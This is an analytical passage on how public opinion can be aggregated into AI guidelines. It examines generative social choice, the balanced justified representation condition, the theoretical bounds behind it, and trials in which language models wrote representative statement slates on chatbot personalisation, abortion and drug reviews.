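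Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its principles. That may be true, but their two surveys differed in two ways. One group saw whole constitutions side by side, while the other saw neither a whole constitution nor a direct comparison. If participants had rated one full constitution without seeing the other, the researchers could have told which difference mattered.

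In either case, people's agreement with single principles poorly predicted which constitution they would choose. Respondents in the Swiss survey also rated articles one at a time, with no alternative to compare them with, so they could still strongly prefer another charter despite their high approval of this one.

### What abstract wording does to agreement

None of these surveys asked the same people to rate both an aim and the rules that follow from it. Prothro and Grigg (1960) did something similar for democracy in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*. They interviewed registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with general statements, such as that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy.

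The researchers then asked the same voters about ten specific cases, and agreement did not reach 90% on any of them. Many people who had endorsed equal influence also said that only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on tax-funded projects. Among the highly educated, 76% in Ann Arbor and 82% in Tallahassee took this view.

Prothro and Grigg chose several cases that involved unpopular groups, including Communists, so their questions may exaggerate how quickly agreement breaks down. Answers about specific cases also did not reliably predict what people did. In Tallahassee, 42% said a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, but when a Black candidate had campaigned there a few months earlier, white residents had not tried to stop the campaign.

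The study nevertheless suggests a different explanation for the 96–98% support in *Chain of Alignment*. Konya and colleagues think that people share aims and disagree mainly about how to achieve them. But the voters who wanted to limit the referendum to taxpayers did not necessarily disagree with other voters about its effects. They may have abandoned equal influence because it conflicted with their belief that people who pay for a project should decide on it, which the general statement had not brought to mind.

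Abstract words can also hide disagreement about meaning. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could give the same answer every time and still approve of something different from the others. The first article of the Swiss charter asks for responses that are "helpful, harmless, and honest", so some of the people who agreed with it may have understood those words differently.

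People who agree on what the principles say may still apply them differently. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, human raters sometimes disagreed about which of two replies was better even when the principles clearly favoured one. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets such cases as people misreading or ignoring the principles.

Specific proposals can still be popular. In a seven-country experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to rate designs for AI regulation that varied in their details. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. The midpoint is a low bar, and the proposals concerned laws rather than a chatbot's behaviour, but the result fits the evidence from 2023 that many concrete rules can win broad support. Abstract wording probably does raise approval in many cases, and how much depends on what people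 would have to give up under the specific version.

Why people disagree about rules affects who should write them. If people disagree mainly about what rules will achieve, experts can write them without taking much control away from the public. If people disagree about which aim should come first, a vote on aims alone leaves experts to decide the questions that divide the public. Researchers could test which explanation is right by telling voters what experts expect each rule to achieve and then asking them to vote on the rules. Sharing these forecasts should reduce disagreement about what the rules will achieve, but not about which aim should come first.

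## What does a guarantee of representation promise?

If people disagree about which aim should come first, any single set of guidelines will favour some of them over others. A slate can instead include a statement for each large group. Fish and colleagues wanted a language model to write such slates, with a mathematical proof that no large, united group would be left out. They call this approach generative social choice. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It usually starts from a fixed list of options, such as the candidates in an election, but here the options are all the statements that anyone could write on a topic.

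Nobody can prove that a language model writes good statements, so Fish and colleagues first assumed a model that answers two kinds of query perfectly and proved what a process built on it would achieve. They then tested how closely a real model came to that ideal.

### People, statements and ratings

Suppose there are n people and the slate has k places. Each person i has a rating uᵢ(s) for every possible statement s, including those nobody has written yet. In the surveys, people rated how well each statement captured their view on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), where 3 meant "well", 4 "very well" and 5 "excellently". The theory treats these ratings as utilities, the economist's term for how much a person values an option.

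Only the order of the ratings matters, so the top rating could count as 6 or 60. But the theory does compare one person's ratings with another's. If Ana never rates anything above "excellently" and Ben readily gives "exceptionally", Ana will look less well represented than Ben even if the slate suits them equally.

Each statement should express a whole viewpoint, and each person is represented by one statement on the slate. Someone who half agrees with all five statements on a slate is therefore poorly represented.

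### The two queries

The discriminative query takes a person and a statement and returns the person's rating, uᵢ(s). In practice, a language model predicts the rating from what the person wrote in a survey.

The generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. If r is 3, the query looks for a statement that three members would all rate highly, whatever the others think of it. If r equals the size of the group, it looks for the statement whose lowest rating is as high as possible.

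Answering the generative query perfectly would require searching all possible statements. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, describe that query as much harder to implement than their own, which draws a statement at random from a fixed source such as a language model. They look for one statement that everyone can live with instead of a slate. Under their condition, 30% of the people can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the source's output to it. This makes the source important, because a minority will find it hard to block what it dislikes if the model seldom writes anything the minority likes.

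### Balanced justified representation

The fairness condition that Fish and colleagues chose is balanced justified representation, or BJR. It starts by matching each person to one statement on the slate, with n/k people for each statement, rounded up or down where necessary. Let m(i) be the statement matched to person i. A slate satisfies BJR if there is at least one such matching for which no group S, statement s and rating t meet all three of these conditions:

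- S contains at least n/k people
- uᵢ(s) ≥ t for everyone in S
- uᵢ(m(i)) < t for everyone in S

For example, with 100 people and five places, any group of 20 is large enough to deserve a statement. If all 20 would rate the same statement 5 or higher, at least one of them must rate their own matched statement 5 or higher.

Satisfying one member out of 20 is a modest guarantee. Fish and colleagues considered a stronger condition, under which no group of n/k people all prefer the same other statement to every statement on the slate. They proved that sometimes no slate can meet it, because preferences can be circular. Suppose one person ranks three statements X, Z, Y, another ranks them Y, X, Z, and a third ranks them Z, Y, X. If the slate contains only X, two of the three prefer Y. If it contains only Y, two prefer Z, and if it contains only Z, two prefer X. Now suppose three more people have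 the same circular preferences over three other statements, and the slate has three places for all six people. One trio will get at most one of its statements, so two of its members, which is n/k people, will prefer the same missing statement.

The equal numbers in the matching also prevent unfairness in how the slate is divided. Suppose three people choose three statements, and two of them hold one view while the third holds the opposite view. If the slate has one statement for the pair's view and two for the third person's, each person agrees with at least one statement. That satisfies justified representation, an older condition without the equal numbers, even though two-thirds of the people get only a third of the slate. BJR requires each statement to be matched to one person, so one of the pair is matched to a statement for the opposite view. Since n/k is 1, that person alone is enough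 to show a violation.

BJR still permits some lopsided slates. In an example from Fish and colleagues, six people choose four statements, and three of the six approve of the same two statements. The slate includes neither of those two. It has one statement that only two of the three approve of, and a separate statement for each of the other three people. Half the people get only one of the four statements, and one of them approves of nothing on the slate. The slate satisfies BJR because n/k is 1.5, so one dissatisfied person is too few to violate it.

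### Process 1 with six people

The procedure that Fish and colleagues call Process 1 fills the slate one place at a time:

1. The generative query finds the statement whose (n/k)-th highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
2. The process adds that statement to the slate.
3. The discriminative query identifies the n/k remaining people who rate the statement highest. The process matches them to it and sets them aside.
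4. The process repeats these steps with everyone else until the slate is full.

Suppose six people are asked whether a chatbot should adapt its political answers to the user, and the slate has room for two statements. Statement A is in favour, statement B is against, and statement C would let the chatbot adapt its tone but not its content. Assume that no other statements are possible.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 |
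|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each statement on the slate will represent three people, so the process compares each statement's third-highest rating. These ratings are 5 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. The process picks A, matches it to persons 1, 2 and 3, and sets those three people aside. Among persons 4, 5 and 6, the third-highest ratings are 1 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, so the process picks C. The six people rate their matched statements 6, 6, 5, 4, 4 and 4.

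Persons 4 and 5 would rather have B, which they rate 6 and 5. But there are only two of them, and BJR protects groups of three. Person 6 would not join them, because Person 6 rates B a 3 and C a 4.

A slate can have 100% approval and still violate BJR. Suppose the slate is {B, C}. Persons 1, 2 and 3 can have C, which they rate 4, and the others can have B, which they rate 6, 5 and 3. Everyone then has a statement that captures their view "well" or better, so approval would be 100% in a survey using that standard. But the slate violates BJR because persons 1, 2 and 3 all rate A at 5 or more and none of them rates B or C above 4, so no matching of people to statements would satisfy it. Printing C twice would give everyone a statement rated "very well" but would violate BJR for the same reason.

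A slate can also satisfy BJR without being the one Process 1 picks. The slate {A, B} does, with an average matched rating of 5.2 and a lowest rating of 3, compared with 4.8 and 4 for {A, C}. Neither BJR nor the theorem about Process 1 determines which of these two slates is better.

### Why the guarantee holds with perfect queries

Fish and colleagues proved that if both queries are perfect, the slate from Process 1 always satisfies BJR. To see why, take any group of at least n/k people who would all rate some statement s at t or higher. Everyone is eventually matched, so consider the first round that matches a member of this group. The whole group is still unmatched when that round starts, so at least n/k of the remaining people would rate s at t or higher. The generative query returns the best statement by this measure, so everyone matched in that round must rate the returned statement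 t or higher. That includes at least one member of the group, which is what BJR requires.

The process also needs only five generative queries and 300 predicted ratings for 100 people and five places. The guarantee covers all possible statements, including any that no participant has thought of, because a perfect generative query would have found them.

### When a query sees too few people

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and describing one person's views can take hundreds of words. Fish and colleagues therefore asked whether the guarantee still holds if each generative query covers only some of the people.

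In the worst case, the guarantee fails if each query covers too few people. Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, and each query can cover at most 16 of them. Imagine one statement that all 100 people approve of and, for every possible set of 16 people, another that only those 16 approve of. A query about any 16 people may return the statement made for them, since they like it as much as the universal one. Five such statements satisfy at most 80 people. The remaining 20 approve of none of the five, even though they all approve of the universal statement and are just numerous enough to be entitled to one of the five places. For n people and k statements, the same argument works if each query covers at most (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people.

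Letting each query see n/k people makes the guarantee possible again, because the process could try every group of that size. With 100 people, however, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20. Fish and colleagues proved that no clever shortcut works for all populations. Even if each query sees an eighth of the people, any process that makes fewer than

(2/k) × e^(n/(12k))

generative queries will fail for some set of preferences. With 10,000 people and ten places, that comes to about 3 × 10³⁵ queries.

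The proof uses a case in which a few popular statements are mixed with a huge number of narrower ones. With 10,000 people, it divides them at random into five camps of about 2,000, each with a statement that all its members approve of. For every possible set of 500 people, there is also a narrow statement that only those 500 approve of. A query covering 1,250 people will include about 250 from each camp. Some narrow statement has the approval of 500 of the 1,250, so the query need not return a camp's statement unless more than 500 of them come from one camp, which is extremely unlikely. Ten narrow statements cover at most 5,000 people. The other 5,000 are spread over five camps, so in at least one camp, 1,000 or more people approve of none of the ten statements, and a group that large deserves a statement among the ten.

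### When opinions have limited complexity

Real opinions are unlikely to look like this. People who share one view tend to share others, and it would be odd to find a separate statement for every random set of 500 people. Fish and colleagues measure this kind of structure with the VC dimension, a concept from machine learning theory. It is the size of the largest group of people, with views drawn from those that are possible, whose ratings can split them in every way. This means that for each subset of the group, there is a statement that everyone in the subset rates above a certain level and everyone else in the group rates below it.

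Suppose opinions lie on a line, and people give higher ratings to statements closer to their own position. For two people, there are statements that appeal to both, to either one alone, and to neither. With three people, no statement can appeal to the outer two but not to the one between them, so the VC dimension is 2. If opinions vary in three such directions, the VC dimension is 4.

When the VC dimension is a finite number d, a version of the process that uses samples can satisfy BJR with high probability. In each round, it draws a random sample of all the people and shows the generative query only those in the sample who still lack a statement. If the sample is large enough, the share of people who rate a statement above any given level will be nearly the same in the sample as among everyone, for all statements and levels at once. The process allows for the small differences that remain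 by using lower thresholds. With five places, a group deserves a statement if it makes up 20% of the people. The query looks for a statement with support from 19% of the sample, and the process then matches 18% of all the people to it. After five rounds, 10% of the people are left, too few to form a group that deserves a statement, and the process divides them equally among the five statements.

The sample must contain about

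16 × C × k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ))

people, where δ is the accepted risk of failure and C is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. The number of participants, n, does not appear in the formula, so the same sample would be enough for a town or a country. But the sample is large. With five places, opinions that vary in three directions and a one-in-a-million risk of failure, it would need about 194,000 people even if C were only 1. The theorem shows that the required size stops growing with the population, and it says little about what size would work in practice.

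With sampling, the discriminative query must still predict every participant's ratings, because the process uses them to match participants to statements. Every participant must therefore have said enough about their views to make those predictions possible. Sampling reduces how much text the generative query has to process, but it does not extend the guarantee to people who never took part.

### What errors do to the guarantee

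Real models make mistakes on both queries, but the proof for Process 1 assumes they make none. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) designed a process whose guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. The process starts at the top of the rating scale and queries the model for the statement that the most people would rate that highly. If the statement has enough supporters, the process selects it and sets those people aside. Otherwise it moves down the scale.

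The new process also accounts for length. Each slate has a word limit, and each person controls an equal share of it. If 80 people share 160 words, each controls two words, and a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters.

The theory describes the errors with four numbers:

- β is the most by which a predicted rating can differ from the true one.
- γ is the number of supporters that a generated statement has, as a fraction of the number that the best statement would have.
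- δ, which here has nothing to do with the risk of failure, is how far those supporters' ratings can fall below the level that the process asked for.
- μ measures how far the model falls short of the length it could have used. A value of 1 means that it makes full use of the limit.

With perfect queries, a group large enough to afford a statement that all its members rate t or higher will have at least one member whose matched statement he or she rates t or higher. With imperfect queries, the group must be larger by a factor of 1/(γμ), and the member's rating may be lower by

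2β + δ

The prediction error counts twice because it can affect the result at two points. The process may underestimate how much people like a good statement and pass over it until the process has moved β points down the scale. It may then overestimate by β how much a member of the group likes the statement it chooses instead.

Suppose that predictions are off by at most one point, generated statements fall at most one point short and have at least 80% of the possible supporters, and statement length adds no further error. Ratings can then fall short by three points, and groups must be 25% larger to be protected. With 100 people and statements that each take up a fifth of the slate, the smallest protected group grows from 20 to 25. If all 25 would rate some statement "exceptionally", at least one of them is guaranteed a statement that they rate "well" or better.

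That is far weaker than the original guarantee, but Boehmer and colleagues proved that no process with equally inaccurate queries can guarantee a smaller loss in ratings. The increase in group size is also close to the best possible for slates with many statements. These results describe the worst case, though. In simulations with 60 artificial participants with random opinions, the slates were considerably more representative than the theorem guarantees.

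The theorem is hard to apply to a real model because β is the largest error for any person and any statement. Fish and colleagues found an average error of just under one point on their scale, so some errors were larger. Nobody can measure γ directly either, because that would require knowing the best statement the model did not write.

### People outside the process

Even with perfect queries, the theorem's guarantee covers only the n people whose views went into the process, such as 100 survey participants. A claim about the public needs a further argument that what holds for the sample also holds for everyone else.

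Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, works out when such arguments succeed for yes-or-no issues. An organiser collects a random sample of answers, each from one person on one issue, and then picks a combined position on all the issues from a set of allowed positions. The danger is that the organiser will pick a position that fits the sample unusually well. Qiu shows that with a large enough sample, every allowed position will have nearly the same average agreement in the sample as in the population. To keep the difference below ε with a risk of failure of at most δ, the sample must contain at least

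(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

answers, where c is a constant and V is the VC dimension of the set of allowed positions. The more freely the organiser can tailor the position, the larger the sample has to be.

A fresh sample can be smaller, because it rates a text that is already fixed. By a standard statistical bound, 738 random respondents are enough to measure support for one text to within five points with 95% confidence. If the organisers use the same survey to pick the most popular of 1,000 texts and to measure its support, they need about 2,120 respondents for the same accuracy and confidence.

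Average agreement can carry over to the public even when fair treatment of minorities does not, because neglecting a fifth of the population may barely change the average. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, prove a result closer to the guarantee required for a slate. They study AI systems that consult simulations of individual people before answering a contentious question. Their condition is related to BJR, under which larger groups can claim several places.

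They note that the exact guarantee may fail to carry over. A group that makes up 20.5% of the public could easily have only 19 members in a sample of 100, and lose its claim to one of five places. They therefore protect only groups that exceed their fair share by some margin ε. They also accept less similar answers than the exact condition would require, and assume that people and answers can be placed as points in a common space where people prefer the answers nearest to them. For a population of N people, the sample then needs

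n = (1/(2ε²)) × log(2kN/δ)

people, chosen at random. Because N appears only inside the logarithm, n grows very slowly. For 8 billion people, ten places, a 5% risk of failure and a margin of four percentage points, it is about 9,000. Kraiczy and colleagues give this figure for a margin of three points, but their formula then produces about 16,000.

The formula gives a much larger margin for small samples. With 100 people, five places and the population of the United States, the margin is 35 points, so a group would need to make up about 55% of the country for the theorem to protect it. This is only a rough guide, because BJR is a different condition and a sample of 100 will usually do better than the worst case. Still, a proof about 100 participants gives very little assurance to a group that makes up 20% of the participants' country.

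### Looking for violations in a fresh sample

A fresh sample offers a more direct test, since new people can rate the slate and some rival statements. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, developed a fast way to check such ratings. They used it on slates of questions that participants in public deliberations wanted to put to experts, and estimated the ratings from how similar the questions were. Their method tests justified representation without requiring equal numbers. For each rival, it finds the largest group whose members all rate the rival above some level and everything on the slate at or below it. It then multiplies the group's size by k/n, and a result of 1 or more is a violation.

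In the six-person example, the slate {B, C} fails this test against A, because persons 1, 2 and 3 all rate A above 4 and everything on the slate at 4 or below, and 3 × 2/6 is 1. The slate {A, C} passes against B, because only persons 4 and 5 would object, and 2 × 2/6 is about 0.67. A slate that fails also violates BJR, since a group that dislikes everything on the slate will be dissatisfied under any matching. If a group objects only under one matching, that is weaker evidence of a violation, because another balanced matching might satisfy the group.

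Passing proves less than failing does because, as De and colleagues point out, a slate can pass against every listed alternative and still lose to one that nobody listed. Suppose persons 4, 5 and 6 would rate a statement D at 6, 6 and 5. The slate {A, C} would then violate BJR, because the same three people rate C at 4 and A even lower. A survey about A, B and C could not reveal this. A perfect generative query would have found D, but a real model may miss it, and the ratings of the finished slate would not show the omission.

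A fresh sample can therefore reveal a violation among its members but cannot rule one out, since BJR covers every possible statement. A violation it reveals may also be due to chance, because a group that makes up just under a fifth of the public could happen to supply 20 of 100 respondents. Fish and colleagues searched for violations among their own new participants but said they could not settle the question conclusively.

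For high-stakes uses, they suggest having participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the generated slate. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed a violation of BJR. Otherwise, they could run the process again or choose a slate that satisfied BJR among the statements people had voted on. This would protect participants if the model overlooked something one of them had written, but a better statement that none of them had thought of could still go unnoticed.

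## How did new participants rate the generated slates?

Fish and colleagues have twice used their process to generate a slate of statements and then shown it to new people. In each trial, a generation sample of 100 people supplied the opinions used to write the slate, and a validation sample of 100 other people rated how well its statements captured their own views. The validation samples did not rate guidelines or model answers.

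### Chatbot personalisation

The first trial, on 1 and 2 November 2023, was about how far a chatbot should adapt to its user. The team recruited US residents through Prolific and balanced both samples by age, gender and race. People in the generation sample considered three scenarios, answered four open questions, and rated six example statements that GPT-4 had written without access to anyone's answers. Those ratings later helped the model predict how each person would rate a new statement.

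The process selected five statements. Each one named a rule as the most important for personalisation, gave a reason and added an example. The rules were:

- Give users control over how far the chatbot adapts to them and what data it receives.
- Let users choose whether the chatbot remembers their data.
- Put privacy and data security first.
- Avoid false or misleading information.
- Protect privacy and collect data only with consent.

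Four of the five statements concern privacy or user control. That much agreement surprised the team, so they read the original answers to check that the model had not invented it. Of the 100 people, 61 had mentioned privacy or data security, 38 had suggested user control, and 72 had mentioned at least one of the two. Each statement represents 20 people, so 72 people are enough for three statements and most of a fourth. Another 16 had mentioned truthfulness but neither of the other themes.

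The validation sample read the same introduction and rated how well each statement captured their "full opinion", from "not at all" through "poorly", "somewhat" and "mostly" to "perfectly". The team then assigned 20 people to each statement. Of the 100 people, 75 had rated their assigned statement "perfectly", 18 had rated it "mostly" and seven had rated it lower.

Some of those seven gave more than one reason. Four did not trust companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe. Three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the risk to privacy, and at least three doubted that chatbots could tell what is true. The four who distrusted companies may care about privacy as much as anyone else but find little reassurance in a consent rule they expect companies to break.

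Seven people are too few to be entitled to a statement on the slate under BJR, the fairness condition that the process aims to satisfy. A group of 20 would be large enough, but its members would all have to come from the 25 people who gave their statement less than the top rating. At least 13 of the 20 would already have a statement that "mostly" captured their view, so BJR would be violated only if all 20 would rate some missing statement "perfectly". Fish and colleagues think this unlikely, and the variety of complaints supports their view. But the trial had no baseline, so it cannot show whether a simpler way of writing five statements would have done as well.

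### Abortion

For the second trial, in August 2024, the team chose a subject on which Americans disagree much more. It balanced the samples by gender and by whether and how people had voted in the 2020 presidential election, but people aged 25 to 44 were still overrepresented. The team recruited 110 people for each survey and removed those who seemed to have used a chatbot or made almost no effort, six from the first survey and seven from the second. A team member who could not see the answers then picked 100 of the remaining people in each survey to restore the balance.

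Each person in the generation sample gave five written answers, including one on where their beliefs came from and one on a case they found hard to judge, and rated five example statements. From these, GPT-4o predicted how each person would rate other statements. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. It ordered 86.7% of pairs correctly, compared with about half by guessing. Ordering accuracy matters more because the process depends only on the order of the ratings.

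In the first trial, Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote bland statements when it saw many people's views at once, and that small changes to the prompt affected the result. They therefore had it write candidates for smaller groups as well, and picked the candidate with the best predicted ratings. To test this, they drew 40 participants at random 50 times, and each time looked for a statement that half of them would rate highly. Candidates written for six people with similar views were the most reliable, but they were the best available in only about a third of the draws. These comparisons all relied on predicted ratings, because the participants never saw the candidates.

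For the abortion trial, the team told the model to leave out points on which group members fundamentally disagreed. This instruction probably shaped one statement on the final slate, which would allow abortion when the mother's life is in danger and, early in pregnancy, after rape or incest. The statement also calls for education to prevent unwanted pregnancies, but takes no position on other cases. Someone could rate it highly because it contains nothing they reject. The survey's instructions may have limited this effect, since they told people that an ideal summary would capture all their thoughts, include their reasoning and be concrete.

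Three other statements on the slate support broadly legal abortion in very similar words, and the last would make abortion illegal in most cases. This division fits the views of the generation sample. When the team grouped participants in that sample by the example statement they had rated highest, about 60 favoured one of the two that supported broadly legal abortion. Another 17 favoured allowing abortion only in certain circumstances, 15 wanted it to be illegal, and 8 favoured restrictions after the first trimester. The last group had no obvious statement of its own on the slate, but it was too small to be entitled to one.

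The validation sample rated ten statements, five from the process's slate and five from a baseline. Of the 100 people, 84 gave their assigned statement on the process's slate one of the top two ratings, "excellently" or "exceptionally".

### How matching raises the score

The average rating for all ten statements was 2.74, slightly below "well". The average for people's assigned statements on the process's slate was 5.31. Most of this difference arose because the team matched people to statements after seeing their ratings.

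Balanced matching assigns equal numbers of people to each statement in whatever way gives the highest total rating. Suppose four people rate two statements:

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 1 |
| Cara | 6 | 4 |
| Dan | 1 | 5 |

Each statement must have two people. Ana and Ben go to A, and Dan goes to B. Cara also prefers A, but she goes to B because moving her lowers the total rating by only two points, compared with six for Ana and four for Ben. The assigned ratings are 6, 5, 4 and 5, an average of 5, although the eight ratings in the table average only 3.5.

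Leaving out the other ratings is reasonable because a slate that covers the range of opinion on abortion has to include statements that many people reject. The 20 people assigned to the statement against abortion were very critical of the three in favour, as one would expect. The average of 2.74 is therefore no better than 5.31 as a measure of representation.

But choosing a good match for each person after they have rated the statements raises the score of any slate. If 100 people picked every rating at random on a scale from 0 to 6, the highest of a person's five ratings would average about 5.3, and 81% of people would give at least one rating of 5 or 6. Requiring equal numbers of people to be assigned to each statement would lower these figures slightly. The actual results for abortion were 5.31 and 84%. On the five-level scale used in 2023, random answers would lead 67% of people to rate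 at least one statement "perfectly" and 92% to rate at least one "mostly" or better. The actual figures were 75% and 93%. Requiring equal numbers did not change them, because nobody had rated another statement higher than their assigned one.

The real participants did not answer at random. In the abortion trial, they rated the three similar statements alike and often rejected the opposing ones. Correlated ratings also give a person fewer chances of a high score by luck than five unrelated ratings would. Still, the calculation shows that a score of 84 or 93 out of 100 means little without a comparison.

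It also weakens another piece of evidence from 2023. Each group of 20 clearly preferred its assigned statement to the other four, which Fish and colleagues took as a sign that the slate captured real differences of opinion. Random ratings would produce the same pattern, because the matching assigns people to statements they rated highly.

### A slate from a single prompt

The abortion trial included a baseline for comparison. The team gave GPT-4o the complete answers of all 100 people in the generation sample in one prompt, and asked for five different beliefs that people in the United States might have about abortion, each worded so that as many people as possible would agree with it. The baseline therefore used the same people's opinions as the process, but without the grouping, the predicted ratings or the selection rule behind the mathematical guarantee.

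The baseline did almost as well as the process. After balanced matching, 78 of the 100 new participants were assigned a baseline statement they had given one of the top two ratings, compared with 84 for the process. The average rating of the assigned statements was 5.15, compared with 5.31 for the process. With only 100 people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The slates themselves differ more than their scores do. The table shows how many statements on each slate took each position.

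| Position on abortion | Process | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly legal | 3 | 2 |
| Legal up to a certain point in pregnancy | 0 | 1 |
| Legal in emergencies and after rape or incest, with no position on other cases | 1 | 0 |
| Illegal with exceptions | 1 | 1 |
| Illegal in all cases | 0 | 1 |

Two of the baseline's five statements would make abortion illegal, at least in most cases, so the matching had to assign 40 people to them. In the generation sample, only about 32 people wanted abortion banned or allowed only in certain circumstances. If the new sample had a similar mix, around eight of those 40 people wanted abortion to be more widely available. That could explain most of the six-person gap. It also fits the ratings: the baseline's statement that abortion should be illegal with exceptions seemed slightly less popular with its assigned group than the other statements were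 with theirs.

On this explanation, the process scored higher because it gave the majority three places instead of two, and the matching gives higher scores to slates that divide their places in proportion to the number of people who hold each view. The gap would probably have been smaller if people could simply have chosen their favourite statement. A politician who wanted to learn what positions people hold might prefer the baseline, because it covers more positions with less repetition, but they would learn more from the process's slate if they also wanted to know how common each position is.

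The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the single prompt, since the team never told the model that each statement would have to represent a fifth of the public. A prompt that explained this might have done as well as the process, and with far fewer calls to a language model. Kraiczy and colleagues rule out the process for AI systems that must respond to users quickly because it needs so many calls.

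The team could have learned more from a third slate, written by GPT-4o without any participants' answers. If that slate had also scored close to 78, the high ratings would have been due more to information about American opinion in the model's training data than to the people in the generation sample.

### Looking for ignored groups

Overall scores can hide a group that both slates serve badly, so Fish and colleagues also searched the new participants' ratings for violations of BJR. A violation would require 20 people who agreed on a better statement. The largest such group had five people for the process's slate and nine for the baseline's.

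This result favours the process, since fewer people agreed on a statement that would have served them better. But both groups had far fewer than 20 people, so each slate satisfied BJR for this sample and the statements searched.

The search does not prove the full guarantee, because the new participants rated only ten statements, and five of those came from the slate under test. The other five did include one view missing from that slate, that abortion should be legal up to a certain point in pregnancy. A statement combining this limit with, for example, a strong religious objection to abortion might have united more people, but nobody rated one.

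GPT-4o also generated both slates from the same 100 people's answers. If it tends to omit a certain view, that view may be missing from both.

### PROSE and its simulated raters

PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine) is a working implementation of the process that Boehmer and colleagues designed to tolerate prediction errors. It uses GPT-4o and needs only some text from each person, not ratings of example statements. The user sets the slate's word limit but not the number of statements.

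The team tested PROSE on four sets of texts. Two sets each contained 80 online reviews of a contraceptive pill, one with ratings spread evenly from 1 to 10 and the other with mostly extreme or middling ratings. The third contained 80 reviews of the weight-loss drug Contrave. The fourth came from 41 people who had taken part in an online consultation about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. The slates could be about 160 words long.

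PROSE was compared with four other methods. One was a version of the same software that chose five statements without limiting their length, as in the earlier trials. Another clustered people by the similarity of their texts and wrote a statement for each cluster. The remaining two were single prompts asking GPT-4o for a slate that gave more words to more common opinions. One prompt included all the texts, and the other only named the topic.

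The table shows the average score, on a scale from 1 to 6, for people's assigned statements. The percentages in brackets are the share of 100 statements PROSE had generated along the way that revealed a violation of its version of BJR.

| | Pill, even ratings | Pill, uneven ratings | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
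| Five statements of any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clusters | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| Single prompt with all texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| Single prompt with topic only | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE had the highest average every time, and its lead was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The two exceptions both concerned the weight-loss drug, where the prompt that only named the topic came close to PROSE and did better than the prompt with all 80 reviews.

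PROSE achieved this even though the matching method favored the single-prompt slates. The team matched people to the statements in those slates after scoring, choosing the matches that gave the highest total, but kept the assignments PROSE had made while building its slate. Doing the same for PROSE would typically have raised its average by about 15%.

The violation figures are a less fair comparison, because PROSE had already considered the rival statements when it built its slates, while the single-prompt slates were generated without them. Even so, some of those statements revealed violations in PROSE's slates too, so no slate in the table satisfied the condition under the assignments used.

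GPT-4o, rather than people, gave all of these scores. It read each person's text and a statement, reasoned through what the statement omitted or contradicted, and gave a score. Boehmer and colleagues write that asking people would have been ideal, but was infeasible for these datasets, which include reviews from the web, and beyond the scope of their work. The experiments therefore contain no approval check, and the people who wrote the texts did not rate the slates either.

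The team tested the model's scores against real votes. In the full Bowling Green data, 51 people had voted for at least five comments by others and against at least five. For 84% of them, the model gave a higher average score to the comments they had voted for than to those they had voted against, well above the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the model's scores, averaged over several comments, usually distinguish what a person likes from what they dislike, but not that a person whose statement scores 3.5 would feel fairly well represented.

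To keep the evaluation independent, the team used a different prompt for these scores than PROSE uses to choose its statements. Both prompts passed the test on real votes equally well, but their estimates of how strongly each person preferred the comments they had voted for correlated at only 0.13. Boehmer and colleagues take this as a sign of independence. It may also mean that at least one prompt measures the strength of preferences poorly, since two good measures of the same thing should agree.

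Human raters might also react differently to the slates themselves. One of PROSE's 14 statements about the pill is the single word "Disappointing." Two others are almost identical, saying that the pill works well once the initial side effects "settle down" or "subside". The team had noticed that language models tend to favour short, generic statements, and corrected for this inside PROSE. The scoring prompt also asks about missing details, but only human raters could confirm that this is enough.

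In the model's scores, PROSE led the single prompt containing all the texts by 0.48 to 0.77 points. When people rated the abortion slates, the earlier process led its single-prompt baseline by only 0.16 points on a scale of similar length. PROSE may be a better process, and the tight word limit may make the task harder for a single prompt. But the model's scores may also exaggerate the advantage, and separating these explanations would require human ratings.

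Even with new patients, the drug-review slate would be hard to test. More than 70% of reviewers in the original data gave the weight-loss drug a 9 or 10, but the team chose reviews with an even spread of ratings to make the task harder. A slate that represents those 80 reviews in proportion would give far too much space to complaints to represent reviewers in general. The team would need to choose new patients with the same spread of ratings, or build a new slate from a representative set of reviews.

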